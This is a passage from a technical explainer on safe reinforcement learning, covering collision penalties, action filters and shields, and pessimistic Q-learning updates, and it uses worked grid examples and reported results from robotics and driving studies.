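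The theory considers only policies that are certain to end, either at the goal or in a hazard. It needs this restriction because it adds up rewards without discounting. A policy that waits forever accumulates step penalties without limit, and including it would make the diameter infinite. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore assume that such policies are infinitely bad, so the theory leaves out the behaviour that a large collision penalty can encourage. In a discounted task, the total penalty for waiting forever may be only 10, and under a step limit it is no more than the penalties for the remaining steps. A designer who applied the formula to such a task could end up with an agent that avoids collisions but never reaches the goal.

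Measuring D and C would require knowing how every policy performs, so the practical version estimates the penalty while the agent learns. In Q-learning, it works as follows:

1. The agent records the lowest and highest rewards it has received, and the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state it has visited. A state's value is its highest Q-value.
2. It subtracts the highest state value from the lowest. The result is the penalty, unless the lowest reward is lower still.
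3. When it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward with this penalty and makes the usual Q-learning update.

This version sets C to 1 and relies on feedback to deal with chance. Each accidental collision lowers the values of nearby states, which can make the next penalty larger. The penalty could keep growing in an irrecoverable state, such as when a car can no longer brake in time. With every crash, the state's value falls towards the penalty and the penalty drops further below that value, as long as the highest state value is positive. This problem does not arise if the agent can always step away from a hazard.

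The team tested the method with Q-learning on a small grid with a goal, a lava cell and a wall in the way. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. A quarter of the time, a random action replaced the agent's choice. They ran 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. Among fixed penalties between 0 and −5, small ones produced policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced failures and learning time well, but the paper plots learning times on a relative scale and gives no exact figures for the trade-off.

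As the probability of a random action rose from 0 to 0.5, the learned penalty grew and the agent took longer, safer routes. Failures still increased, which was unavoidable because the agent started next to the lava. Staying still was never attractive on this grid because, without discounting, fifty steps of waiting lowered the total reward as much as the largest fixed penalty. We can therefore learn little from this test about tasks where waiting carries little penalty.

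Nangue Tasse and colleagues also added the learned penalty to TRPO, another policy-gradient method, and trained a simulated robot to reach goals among obstacles. The robot collided far less often than with plain TRPO or with two methods that limit a separate collision cost. Its total reward was lower, and the authors acknowledge that the policies are very risk-averse. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same team, presents the method in its simplest form. The penalty is the gap between the lowest and highest estimated state values, and there are no new settings to tune.

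### Penalties that begin before contact

A penalty that applies only on contact is zero everywhere outside the obstacle. If each step is also penalized, the route with the lowest total penalty passes right beside the obstacle, and a small error in the obstacle's position or size leads to a collision. Penalizing danger or closeness moves the best route farther away.

Zachary Lipton and colleagues proposed an early version for Q-learning in 2016, called *intrinsic fear*. As Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe it, the agent trains a second model, F, to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. It multiplies this estimate by a chosen fear factor λ and subtracts the result from the update target:

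r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

The deduction applies even where the agent can still turn away, so it gives the agent a reason to keep its distance that a plain collision penalty does not. The deductions also add up along a route. If F is 0.1 in each of ten corridor cells and λ is 20, the agent loses 2 at every step and, with γ = 0.9, a discounted total of about 13 over the corridor, even if it never collides there.

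The best policy under these targets can therefore differ from the best policy under the original reward. The estimate also depends on how the agent behaved while collecting data. If clumsy exploration caused crashes in a corridor, F stays high there until the model learns from safer crossings, which it cannot do if the agent avoids the corridor.

*Risk-Aware High-level Decisions for Automated Driving at Occluded Intersections with Reinforcement Learning* (Kamran, Fernandez Lopez and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula for risk instead of a learned estimate. A simulated car had to cross an intersection where an obstacle hid part of the traffic. It learned by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. The car could stop or drive at 1 or 5 metres per second.

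The risk reward ranges from 0 to −1. It is 0 if the car can still stop before the other vehicle's path or can clear that path at least three seconds before the other vehicle arrives. It falls towards −1 as both margins shrink. The formula also includes a hypothetical vehicle approaching at the speed limit from just out of sight. The total reward weights the risk reward at 0.8 and the car's speed, as a share of its maximum, at 0.2.

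The agent therefore earns nothing for standing still safely and 0.2 per step for driving safely at full speed. Even when the car can no longer stop in time, driving at full speed earns a positive reward if the gap is longer than about 1.5 seconds. The two weights determine how much margin the agent will give up for progress.

Kamran and colleagues compared this risk-aware agent with one that received −2 for a collision, +1 for a successful crossing and almost nothing in between. The collision-only agent tended to drive fast towards the hidden area and then stop abruptly. The risk-aware agent drove slowly more often, stopped less, and succeeded more often in dense traffic and with severe occlusion. It also stopped less than a hand-written rule that always chose the fastest speed that was safe in the worst case. When the team cut the sensor range from 70 to 40 metres, no speed was guaranteed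 to be safe under the rule, so the rule-based vehicle failed to cross, while the risk-aware agent still got through. In this case, a penalty that began before contact reduced both risk and unnecessary waiting, probably because the agent was also rewarded for moving.

The robot-arm study gives the most detailed figures on how much collision penalties reduce arrivals at the goal. Its reward includes an artificial potential field, a penalty that begins 8 cm from each pillar and grows with the square of the intrusion into that zone. Despite the name, this is not potential-based shaping, because it penalizes the agent for being close rather than for a change in potential, and it is meant to change the best policy. At 4 cm from a pillar, the field's penalty is already 0.375 per step, nearly twice the separate penalty for being inside one.

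Over 30 training runs with PPO, the agent with the field had no collisions in the final tests and reached 93.5% of its goals. Without the field, it collided in 4.0% of episodes and reached 99.0% of its goals. The agent with the field missed goals mainly at the far edge of the goal area, where it reached 84%, compared with 98% elsewhere. The agent without the field reached 99% in both parts.

The author did not establish why the far goals were harder. They lie at least 4 cm outside the field, so the penalty does not apply there. The 100-step limit also left enough time, since the journey takes about a dozen steps. Because the same training produced collision-free arrivals at most of these goals, the failures to reach the rest look more like a result of over-caution or incomplete learning than an unavoidable consequence of avoiding collisions.

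The study also varied the collision penalty and the weight of the field. The arm could not observe the pillars and had trained only with a radius of 30 mm, so pillars with a radius of 55 mm tested whether it had left any margin:

| Reward | Runs | Closest approach | Arrivals without collision, 30 mm pillars | Arrivals without collision, 55 mm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0.2, no field | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
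| Penalty 5, no field | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Penalty 10, no field | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Penalty 0.2, field at half weight | 10 | 25.0 mm | 91.0% | 51.8% |
| Penalty 0.2, standard field | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Penalty 0.2, field at double weight | 10 | 67.8 mm | 55.6% | 54.4% |

Making the penalty 25 times larger left the margin almost unchanged, as one would expect if the penalty does not spread to places from which the agent can still turn away. Making it 50 times larger cut collisions with the original pillars from 6.5% to 1.0% but produced a reliable margin in only a few runs. The standard field produced a margin in every run but made the path about 19% longer. With the original pillars, the field did not significantly change how often the agent arrived without a collision, because the collisions it prevented were roughly offset by the goals the agent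 missed.

Doubling the weight of the field caused a different kind of failure. In three of ten runs, the agent failed to learn the task and reached the goal at most 8% of the time. The other seven runs mostly succeeded, so the average success rate of 55.6% describes neither group well. Similar failures occurred at the standard weight with two other learners, SAC and TD3, which estimate Q-values but use a separate network to choose actions. With each, two of 20 runs reached fewer than half of the goals. A designer who trained only one agent could easily miss this risk.

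Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, multiply the navigation reward by a measure of safety instead of subtracting a charge. At each step, they simulate 150 possible one-second movements and estimate the volume of space that the agent can reach without a collision. The reward is

r = r_d × log(c × volume)

where r_d rises from near 0 far from the target to 1 at the target, and c is a safety coefficient. A lower c makes the agent more cautious. Speed matters as well as distance, because a fast-moving drone near a wall has fewer collision-free movements left than a slow one in the same place.

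Daubt and Redder trained a simulated drone with PPO and tested it on 100 maps. The success rate rose from 82% with the plain navigation reward to 89% with c = 10, 92% with c = 1 and 99% with c = 0.5. The average time to clear the obstacle rose from 6.6 to 7.6 seconds in the most cautious version. More caution led to more arrivals because the drone completed trips that would otherwise have ended in crashes. They did not run significance tests or compare the method with other safe-learning methods.

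Multiplication gives the agent little reward for idling in open space far from the target, because r_d is close to 0 there. The formula can still discourage arrival if the target is in a tight space, because the logarithm is negative when c × volume is below 1, and moving closer to the target then lowers the reward.

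## Blocking dangerous actions

A collision penalty makes a dangerous action less attractive, but the agent can still take it. An action filter removes the action, whatever its Q-value. The second-best-action rule on the six-by-six grid was a simple filter. A good filter can prevent collisions from the first training episode, but the designer has to work out in advance which actions are dangerous. A filter can also block every route to the goal, or leave the agent with Q-values that keep leading it back to a route it cannot use.

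### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide filters into three groups by how they change the agent's action:

- *Action replacement* lets the agent propose an action and substitutes a safe one if the proposal fails a check. The substitute can be a random safe action or the output of a backup controller, such as an emergency brake.
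- *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one, such as a slightly gentler turn. It needs a measure of distance between actions, which a choice between up, down, left and right may not have.
- *Action masking* removes the forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so the agent picks only from the safe action set.

In Q-learning, a masked agent takes the action with the highest Q-value in the safe action set and draws its random exploratory moves from the same set. If only the best action is forbidden, masking and the second-best-action rule give the same greedy move. They can still produce very different agents, depending on whether the update also accounts for the filter.

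### How a filter can cause a loop

Suppose that an agent stands at a junction, J. The goal is two moves away through cell B, or six moves away by a detour. Cell A lies behind J, away from the goal. Reaching the goal pays 100, all other moves pay nothing, and γ = 0.9. The agent learned its Q-values while B was clear. An obstacle now stands in B and the filter forbids the move, but the obstacle is not part of the state, so the Q-values are the same as before:

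| Move at J | Calculation | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Through B | 0.9 × 100 | 90 |
| Back to A | 0.9³ × 100 | 72.9 |
| Along the detour | 0.9⁵ × 100 | 59.0 |

At J, the highest-valued action the filter allows is to go back to A. Its Q-value is high because it includes returning to J and then taking the short route through B. From A, the greedy action is to return to J, where the filter forbids B again. The agent moves between J and A until time runs out, even though a safe route is open the whole time.

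The same thing can happen with other distances. If the blocked route takes n moves and the detour takes m, their values are 100γ^(n−1) and 100γ^(m−1). Going back adds two moves to the blocked route, so its value is 100γ^(n+1). The agent prefers going back if

100γ^(n+1) > 100γ^(m−1), or m > n + 2

The agent therefore loops whenever the detour is more than two moves longer than the blocked route. The size of the reward, the discount factor and a fixed penalty per step do not affect this.

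On an open grid, walking around one occupied cell adds at most two moves, so going back is never strictly better than the detour. This loop alone may not explain why the agent in the 2021 experiment rarely reached the goal. Detours are often much longer in a building with corridors and doors, so the problem should be common there.

More training with the filter switched on does not necessarily help. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) proves that standard Q-learning converges to the same Q-values whether or not something replaces the agent's actions throughout training. The update target takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, including those the filter forbids. Moving from A to J therefore keeps its value of 0.9 × 90 = 81.

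The proof requires the agent to keep updating every entry in the table, so it covers only filters that sometimes allow each action. If the filter always forbids an action, the agent never takes it, and the action's Q-value stays at its initial value. An initial value of 0 is harmless in this example because every real route is worth more. But it can mislead an agent that loses a point per step, because a long route may have a negative value, which makes the forbidden action's 0 the maximum.

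### Restricting the update to safe actions

The solution is to take the maximum in the update target over safe actions only:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), with a′ restricted to the safe action set in s′

At J, the best safe action is now the detour, worth 59.0. Moving from A to J is worth 0.9 × 59.0 = 53.1, and going back from J to A is worth 0.9 × 53.1 = 47.8. Going back can no longer be the best choice, because it is worth only 0.81 times as much as the best safe action at J. The agent therefore takes the detour and reaches the goal in six moves. The four extra moves are unavoidable if it doesn't go through B.

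This calculation assumes that the obstacle is in B at every update. If B is sometimes clear and the state does not include this, the value of returning to J is an average over both cases. With these numbers, an agent that finds B occupied will still turn back if B was clear on more than about 45% of its returns to J during training. Turning back is sensible if the obstacle comes and goes, because the agent is in effect waiting for B to clear. But if the obstacle stays in B for the rest of the episode, an agent that has stopped learning will loop as before. Including the obstacle in the state avoids the problem but makes the table larger.

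### What the agent records when the filter intervenes

An agent can also learn about the filter from the way it records an intervention. Krasowski and colleagues list four options. Suppose that the update uses the ordinary maximum and that the filter answers every attempt to enter B by sending the agent to A:

| Recorded for the update | Q-value of moving to B |
|---|---|
| The proposed move (B) and the reward received | Falls to 47.8 |
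| The proposed move and the reward minus a penalty | Falls to 47.8 minus the penalty |
| The executed move (A) and the reward received | Stays at 90 |
| Both the executed move and the penalized proposal | Falls to 47.8 minus the penalty |

Recording the proposed move breaks the loop because the entry for B then describes what happens when the agent tries to go there. But unless the state shows the obstacle, the entry also falls for times when B is clear. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that recording the executed move may suit methods such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions that their own policy did not choose. In this example, however, recording the executed move works only when combined with the restricted maximum.

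Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, use another option: a rejected action leaves the agent where it is and incurs a penalty. At J, an attempt to enter B would then be worth 0.9 × 59.0 = 53.1 minus the penalty. Even with no penalty, this is less than the value of the detour, because the attempt wastes a step. In tests on robot control and resource allocation, their agents learned to propose mostly acceptable actions and made faster progress than earlier methods.

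Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and stabilizing a simulated quadrotor. All three methods prevented safety violations. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and penalizing the agent for each intervention improved training. But both tasks required holding a position, so the tests could not show whether these methods make an agent stall on the way to a goal.

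Some recent theory is more encouraging about reaching the goal. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained and deployed with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints built in. This is compatible with Langlois and Everitt's result because the learner treats the filter as part of the environment, so its values account for the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same arrangement for competing robots, which learn strategies that avoid unnecessary interventions. *FAITH* (2026) derives a similar equivalence for a perfect filter but warns that it does not hold for the learned filter its robots use.

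A filter is also easier to change if it is added after training. *Follow the STARs* (2025) explains that if the filter is part of training, any change to the system or the safety rules means computing the policy again. However, an agent trained without the filter has had no chance to learn which routes the filter blocks.

### Constrained Q-learning on a motorway

Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Multi Time-scale Constraints in Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, tested the restricted update against a filter applied only after learning. They first give a small example with one unsafe state and a filter that looks two steps ahead:

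- Plain Q-learning takes a path through the unsafe state and earns +2.
- With the filter added afterwards, the agent starts along the same path because its Q-values still include the +2. When the filter finally intervenes, the only safe exit left is worth +0.5.
- With the filter in the update, the agent takes a different path from the start and earns +1.

With the late filter, the agent therefore earns only half of the return it could have earned safely, though it still finishes, unlike the agent at the junction.

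Kalweit and colleagues prove that policy iteration, a method that needs a full model of the environment, finds the best policy under such constraints. They leave the theory of sample-based learning to future work. *RECREG* (2026) supplies part of that theory by showing that, with bounded non-negative rewards and a fixed safe action set, repeated restricted updates converge to the best Q-values the set allows.

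The restriction should also reduce the experience the agent needs, since it no longer has to learn what happens after a forbidden action. The survey *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that masking consistently speeds up learning in mobile robots, driving and traffic-signal control.

The main experiment used a simulated motorway with 20 to 80 vehicles. The agent could keep its lane, move left or move right, while a separate controller handled acceleration and the distance to the car in front. The reward was highest at the desired speed. There were three constraints:

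- The simulator's safety check had to approve every lane change.
- The car had to keep right when there was a gap of at least ten seconds ahead in both its own lane and the lane to its right.
- The car could make no more than two lane changes in ten seconds. The agent learned a second value to predict how many it would make.

All agents learned by deep Q-learning from the same 500,000 recorded steps, which came from a controller that changed lanes at random whenever it was safe. The results are averages over ten training runs.

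The agent with the restricted update drove close to the desired speed and varied least between runs. Kalweit and colleagues describe it as the only one that satisfied every constraint at every step, based on the predicted number of lane changes. Its actual lane changes broke the comfort limit in 3.1% of decisions on average, from 1.8% with 80 vehicles to 4.3% with 40.

The agent with the filter added afterwards never changed lanes and performed worst. The paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that the agent's Q-values were for a driver who could change lanes freely, so the filter may have rejected most of the moves with high Q-values and left staying in lane as the only option.

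The team also tried adding penalties for breaking the keep-right and comfort rules to the reward or the training loss, testing 50 combinations of weights for each approach. The resulting agents either drove fast and broke many rules or broke few rules and drove slowly. Some only drove straight ahead.

Kalweit and colleagues also trained the restricted agent on about 20,000 steps from recordings of German motorways. It matched the agent trained in simulation when there were 20 to 40 vehicles but did worse with 50 or more. Even so, it outperformed the late-filter agent, which had trained in the simulator used for the test.

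This is good evidence for putting the filter in the update rather than adding it after learning from the same recordings. It is weaker evidence about collisions, because every agent used the safety check when choosing actions. The task also had no destination, so the drawback of caution was lost speed rather than missed arrivals.

### When no safe action is left

If no action is safe, the restricted maximum is undefined and a masked agent has nothing to choose from. Hung and colleagues assume this never happens. In the motorway experiment, staying in lane always counted as safe. The action-space survey describes a lane-change filter that hands over to adaptive cruise control when it finds no safe action. A robot might stop instead, but stopping is not always safe, as shown by the robot that pedestrians walked into.

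When no safe action remains, the cause is often a filter that looks only one step ahead. Suppose a corridor one cell wide ends in a wall and an obstacle can follow the agent in. Each move forward is safe on its own, so the filter allows it. Once the agent reaches the wall with the obstacle in the cell behind it, every move leads to a collision. The filter should have kept the agent from entering the corridor.

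A designer who knows how the agent and the obstacle can move is able to find such traps by working backwards:

1. Forbid every action that can cause an immediate collision.
2. Forbid every action that can lead to a state with no allowed actions.
3. Repeat the second step until nothing changes.

In the corridor, this procedure first rules out the move to the end, then the move before it, and eventually the move into the entrance. If the agent starts in a state with an allowed action, it will have one in every later state. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a filter with this property *non-blocking*. A non-blocking filter can still forbid every route to the goal, as long as it lets the agent wait or walk in circles.

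### Filters that block too much

A filter that must never allow a dangerous action will usually block some safe ones too. Krasowski and colleagues explain that such filters check a deliberately oversized set of possible next states, to allow for model errors and unpredictable movement. If the filter treats every cell that an obstacle might enter as occupied, it may block a doorway that the obstacle would never have used. Training cannot recover the goals missed through this over-caution, because the agent cannot test whether the filter was wrong.

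Allowing a little risk at each step can reopen the doorway, but a filter that accepts a 1% chance of collision on every move could allow a 63% chance of at least one collision over 100 moves. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes this dilemma for *shields*, the usual name for filters built with formal methods. Classical shields guarantee safety but are too conservative, while shields with a threshold for each action allow more but don't guarantee any level of overall safety. To keep total risk below a limit without needless restrictions, the filter may have to take into account the agent's earlier moves. It may then block a risky move for an agent that has already taken one risk, but allow the same move from the same cell for an agent that hasn't.

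Still, an agent can reach its goal under a strict filter. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while an adversary tried to catch it. The shield masked unsafe actions and allowed no risk. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary, whereas the agent in the 2021 experiment avoided its adversary but hardly ever reached the goal. The newer shield used a model of the adversary to look beyond the next step, and it was in place throughout training. The adversaries and grids also differed, so we can't tell which change mattered most.

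Designers can also write the goal into the filter's specification. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents filters, called shields, that enforce safety while keeping the task achievable. If the environment breaks a shield's assumptions, the method revises the specification and weakens the goal only when necessary. In a mine-pump problem and the Atari game *Seaquest*, agents with these shields earned near-optimal rewards and met every logical requirement.

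If no model is available, the filter has to be learned. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, tested an early version on five-by-five grids with one goal cell and one lava cell. An episode ended when the agent reached either cell or after 50 steps. The agent trained with deep Q-learning on between one and 1,000 grids and then faced new ones.

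After training the agent, the team trained a classifier, called a blocker, on the agent's recorded moves to predict which ones would lead straight into lava. During testing, the blocker checked the greedy action first, then the second-best, and so on. If it rejected every action, the episode ended.

On grids where the agent could see only part of the map, the blocker reduced the number of episodes that ended in lava. But when the agent had trained on more than 100 grids, it solved fewer new ones with the blocker than without it. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker raised too many false alarms. Loops like the one at the junction may have contributed, since the agent had learned its Q-values before the blocker existed. The blocker also checked only for immediate danger, so it would have missed an action that made a catastrophe unavoidable several steps later. Later methods replace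 this check with a learned estimate of long-term risk.

### Learning only from safe behaviour

A learned blocker needs examples of accidents. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, try to avoid all accidents during training. Their agent collects experience with a *behaviour policy*, a rule for choosing actions that someone has already designed to stay within safe states. This policy can be far from optimal, but it has to be random enough to try different safe actions. The agent can also learn from recordings of safe behaviour.

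An agent that never visits dangerous states cannot learn that they are dangerous. The update target therefore gives little weight to actions that the behaviour policy rarely takes:

r + γ · λ · ln Σ π(a′) · exp(Q(s′, a′) / λ)

The sum runs over the actions in the next state, and π(a′) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a′. Lim and colleagues mix in a small probability for every action so that no action has zero probability. λ controls how strongly the behaviour policy influences the result, which is close to the ordinary maximum when λ is very small and close to the average under the behaviour policy when λ is very large.

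Suppose that, at the junction, a neural network wrongly gives the forbidden move to B a value of 90, while going back is worth 47.8 and the detour 59.0. The behaviour policy chooses B with probability 0.01 and each of the other moves with probability 0.495. With λ = 10, the value of J used in the target is 57.7, close to that of the detour. With λ = 1, it is 85.4, so the error at B still largely determines it. Unlike a mask, this update only discourages forbidden actions, so a large enough error can still distort the target.

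The first experiment used *FrozenLake*, a four-by-four grid with holes in the ice. The behaviour policy never stepped towards a hole. The new method and standard Q-learning both learned from this policy and ended up with a higher success rate than it had. The new method learned faster and varied less between runs. The Q-values of moves into holes stayed at zero under both methods because the agent never tried those moves. Standard Q-learning tended to overestimate the value of cells near the holes.

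The second experiment, *CartPole*, involved balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each step earned one point, up to 500. An episode ended early if the pole tilted more than 12 degrees or the cart left its track. Lim and colleagues counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. They took their behaviour policies from a conventional controller or recordings of it, and tested six combinations of action type and behaviour policy with five runs each.

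With two discrete actions, left and right, the new method consistently reached the best possible return, while most of the older methods failed or were unstable. To compare risk fairly, the team grouped agents by return. At most return levels, the new method had a smaller maximum tilt and fewer episodes with an unsafe tilt than the alternatives. At a return of about 500, it had the smallest maximum tilt in all six settings and the lowest rate of unsafe episodes in almost all of them.

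In two of the settings with continuous actions, however, the agent appeared safe but earned low returns. Lim and colleagues call it overly conservative and attribute this to a poor estimate of the behaviour policy. Some older methods did better in these settings by trying actions beyond those in the data. The agent may not have been safe either, because an agent cannot earn a low return in CartPole by waiting. If an episode ended early without a large tilt, the cart must have left its track, and none of the risk measures counted that as a failure.

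## Updates that weight bad outcomes more heavily

In the first worked example, a move ended in a collision one time in ten and otherwise had a target of 53. Plain Q-learning averages the two outcomes, so the Q-value settled at 37.7. A pessimistic update weights the collision by more than its probability, so the move ends up with a lower value. The update doesn't change the rewards or rule out any action.

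Designers have applied this pessimism to chance events, to the agent's own later actions and to errors in what it has learned. The choice affects how often the agent reaches the goal, because some of these rules keep the full value of a risk-free route while others reduce it at every step.

### Worst cases and weighted surprises

The most extreme rule is Q̂-learning, which Heger (1994) introduced in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*. It looks for the policy with the best worst case. Heger worked with costs, but in terms of rewards the update is

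Q(s, a) ← min { Q(s, a), r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) }

The rule has no learning rate and no setting for how cautious the agent should be. The table's values start high and can only fall. In the example, the first collision lowers the entry to −100, and it stays there however often the move later succeeds. A one-in-a-million collision would have the same effect once it happened. If every route to the goal carries some risk, an agent that can wait safely will usually wait.

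A gentler rule keeps the ordinary target and changes the size of the correction. Let δ be the gap between the target and the current estimate, so that a positive δ is a good surprise and a negative δ a bad one. The update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 − k)δ if δ is positive

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(1 + k)δ if δ is negative

The parameter k lies between −1 and 1. When k is 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning, and as k approaches 1, the learned values approach the worst case. A negative k makes the agent seek risk. With k = 0.5, a bad surprise counts three times as much as a good one of the same size. The collision then has a weight of 25% instead of 10%.

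An agent can also learn the whole distribution of future costs instead of only the average. Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) do this in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* and add a term for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. In the example, collisions make up half of the worst 20% of outcomes, so the CVaR for that share is −23.5, halfway between −100 and 53.

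| Rule | Setting | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | none | 37.7 |
| Unequal weights | k = 0.5 | 14.8 |
| CVaR | worst 20% | −23.5 |
| Unequal weights | k = 0.9 | −50.8 |
| Worst case | none | −100 |

If a move always has the same outcome, that outcome is also the worst case, so all of these rules give the move the same value as plain Q-learning does. None of them should keep an agent off a route that is certain to be safe.

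### Why Sarsa keeps away from a cliff

Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning that becomes cautious without any setting for risk. Its update target is

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, which is sometimes a random exploratory one. Q-learning uses the best next action instead.

The standard illustration is a grid called cliff walking, where a cliff lies between the start and the goal. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) uses it with a reward of −1 for each move and −100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends the agent back to the start. In the usual layout, the cliff is ten cells long, and the shortest route runs along its edge and takes 13 moves.

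With ε = 0.1 and four directions, the agent has a 2.5% chance of randomly stepping off the cliff from each cell on the edge, which gives a 22% chance of falling over a ten-cell trip. Q-learning leaves these falls out of its target, so it learns the edge route. Sarsa includes them, so each edge cell loses about 2.5 points, plus the points lost by starting again. A route one row further in takes only two more moves in total, so Sarsa learns to walk further from the cliff.

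This caution makes sense only while the agent explores, and afterwards the extra moves are wasted. If ε shrinks to zero during training, Sarsa's target becomes the same as Q-learning's, and the agent no longer has a reason to take the detour.

### Planning for the agent's own mistakes

Chris Gaskett's β-pessimistic Q-learning, from 2003, makes a similar allowance for mistakes but does not tie it to exploration. It mixes the best and worst action values in the next state:

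r + γ · [ (1 − β) · max Q(s′, a′) + β · min Q(s′, a′) ]

The result is the value for an agent that, at every later step, takes its worst action with probability β and its best action otherwise. With β = 0, the rule is ordinary Q-learning. Sarsa spreads its random moves over all the actions, whereas this rule puts all of β on the worst one.

Klima and colleagues' Q(κ) has the same formula for a single agent, but they interpret β as the probability that an attacker takes control at each step and chooses the action that is worst for the agent. The agent can then prepare for attacks that never happen in training. Their general version replaces the attacker with any assumed source of trouble, such as a fault that makes the robot move at random. They proved that Q(κ) converges for a fixed β, and that it converges to the ordinary Q-values if β shrinks to zero.

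They tested it on the cliff and on Puddle World, a six-by-six grid where one learner controls a robot's vertical movement and another controls its horizontal movement. The robot loses one point for each move and 100 for stepping into a puddle, which also returns it to the start. Ordinary Q-learning found a route of six moves. With β = 0.01 the route was still six moves long but stayed further from the puddles. With β = 0.1 the route grew to eight moves.

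Klima and colleagues then trained agents without attacks and tested them at attack rates from 0.1% to 20% per step, with β set to the true rate. In Puddle World, Q(κ) outperformed the standard methods at every rate. On the cliff grid, at some rates, it did about as well as Sarsa or Expected Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that averages over the possible next actions. They attribute this to the small number of safe routes on that grid. When they fixed β at 0.1 and varied the true rate from 2.5% to 20%, their methods still outperformed the others in most cases.

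Neither test could show whether pessimism stops an agent from setting out for the goal. An agent lost a point at every step and there was no discounting, so one that never reached the goal would have lost points without limit.

### A safe corridor the agent will not enter

Suppose a corridor one cell wide runs beside a drop. In each cell the agent can move forward or step off the edge, and it always moves as intended. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, falling gives −100, and either one ends the episode. Other moves give no reward, and there is no discounting.

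Let Qₙ be the value of moving forward when the goal is n moves away. The last move reaches the goal, so Q₁ = 100. Further back, the β rule gives

Qₙ = (1 − β) · Qₙ₋₁ + β · (−100)

Adding 100 to both sides turns this into Qₙ + 100 = (1 − β) · (Qₙ₋₁ + 100). Each extra move therefore multiplies the distance above −100 by 1 − β. That distance is 200 at the last move, so

Qₙ = 200 · (1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹ − 100

With β = 0.1, the values one, two and three moves from the goal are 100, 80 and 62. They fall to 6.3 at seven moves and −4.3 at eight.

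Now suppose that the agent can choose at the entrance to stay out for good, which is worth 0. It will refuse any corridor for which the value of moving forward is negative:

| β | Longest corridor it enters | Value at that length | Value with one more move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 moves | 2.7 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 7 moves | 6.3 | −4.3 |
| 0.2 | 4 moves | 2.4 | −18.1 |

Yet this agent would never fall. Moving forward is always worth more than −100, so if someone placed the agent anywhere in the corridor, it would walk straight to the goal. Over-caution alone reduces its arrival rate in a long corridor to 0%, when 100% is possible without a collision.

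Pessimism compounds with each step. The agent refuses to enter a corridor once (1 − β)ⁿ⁻¹ falls below one half, which takes about 0.7/β further moves, so doubling β roughly halves the longest corridor it will enter. If a designer tunes β on a small grid, the same agent may never set out in a large building.

A larger reward for reaching the goal helps only a little. With β = 0.1, raising it from 100 to 1,000 extends the longest corridor the agent will enter from 7 moves to 23. A larger collision penalty makes the agent accept only much shorter corridors. If the reward is −1,000 for a fall and 100 for the goal, the agent refuses a corridor only two moves long. Under plain Q-learning, the larger penalty would make no difference here.

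Staying out is worth 0 only if that decision is final. If the agent could wait and choose again at every step, the rule would also lower the value of waiting, because entering would be the worst action available at the next step. Waiting would end up exactly as bad as entering if there were no discounting, but any discounting would make waiting better, and the agent would stay outside until time ran out.

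The same refusal would be right if a fault or attack actually took control on one step in ten, because an agent crossing the eight-move corridor would then fall 52% of the time. Whether the caution is excessive therefore depends on how close β is to the true rate of faults or attacks.

Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) used a rule of this kind to model anxious avoidance in people. In such a model, a person can know how to get through a situation safely but doubt that they will act correctly later. The doubt builds up over the steps ahead, so they may avoid situations that come long before any danger. In the corridor, practice would not remove the avoidance, since a fixed β adds the same pessimism to every update however often the agent succeeds.

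### Pessimism about what the agent has learned

Thomas and colleagues, whose bound on the collision penalty appeared earlier, took the minimum over predictions instead of actions. In the theory, their agent's learned model gives a set of possible next states, written T̂(s, a), and the "Bellmin" operator assumes the worst of them:

Q(s, a) = r + γ · min max Q(s′, a′)

The minimum runs over the states s′ in T̂(s, a), and the maximum over the actions a′. If T̂(s, a) always contains the true next state, the resulting Q-value is never higher than the true one.

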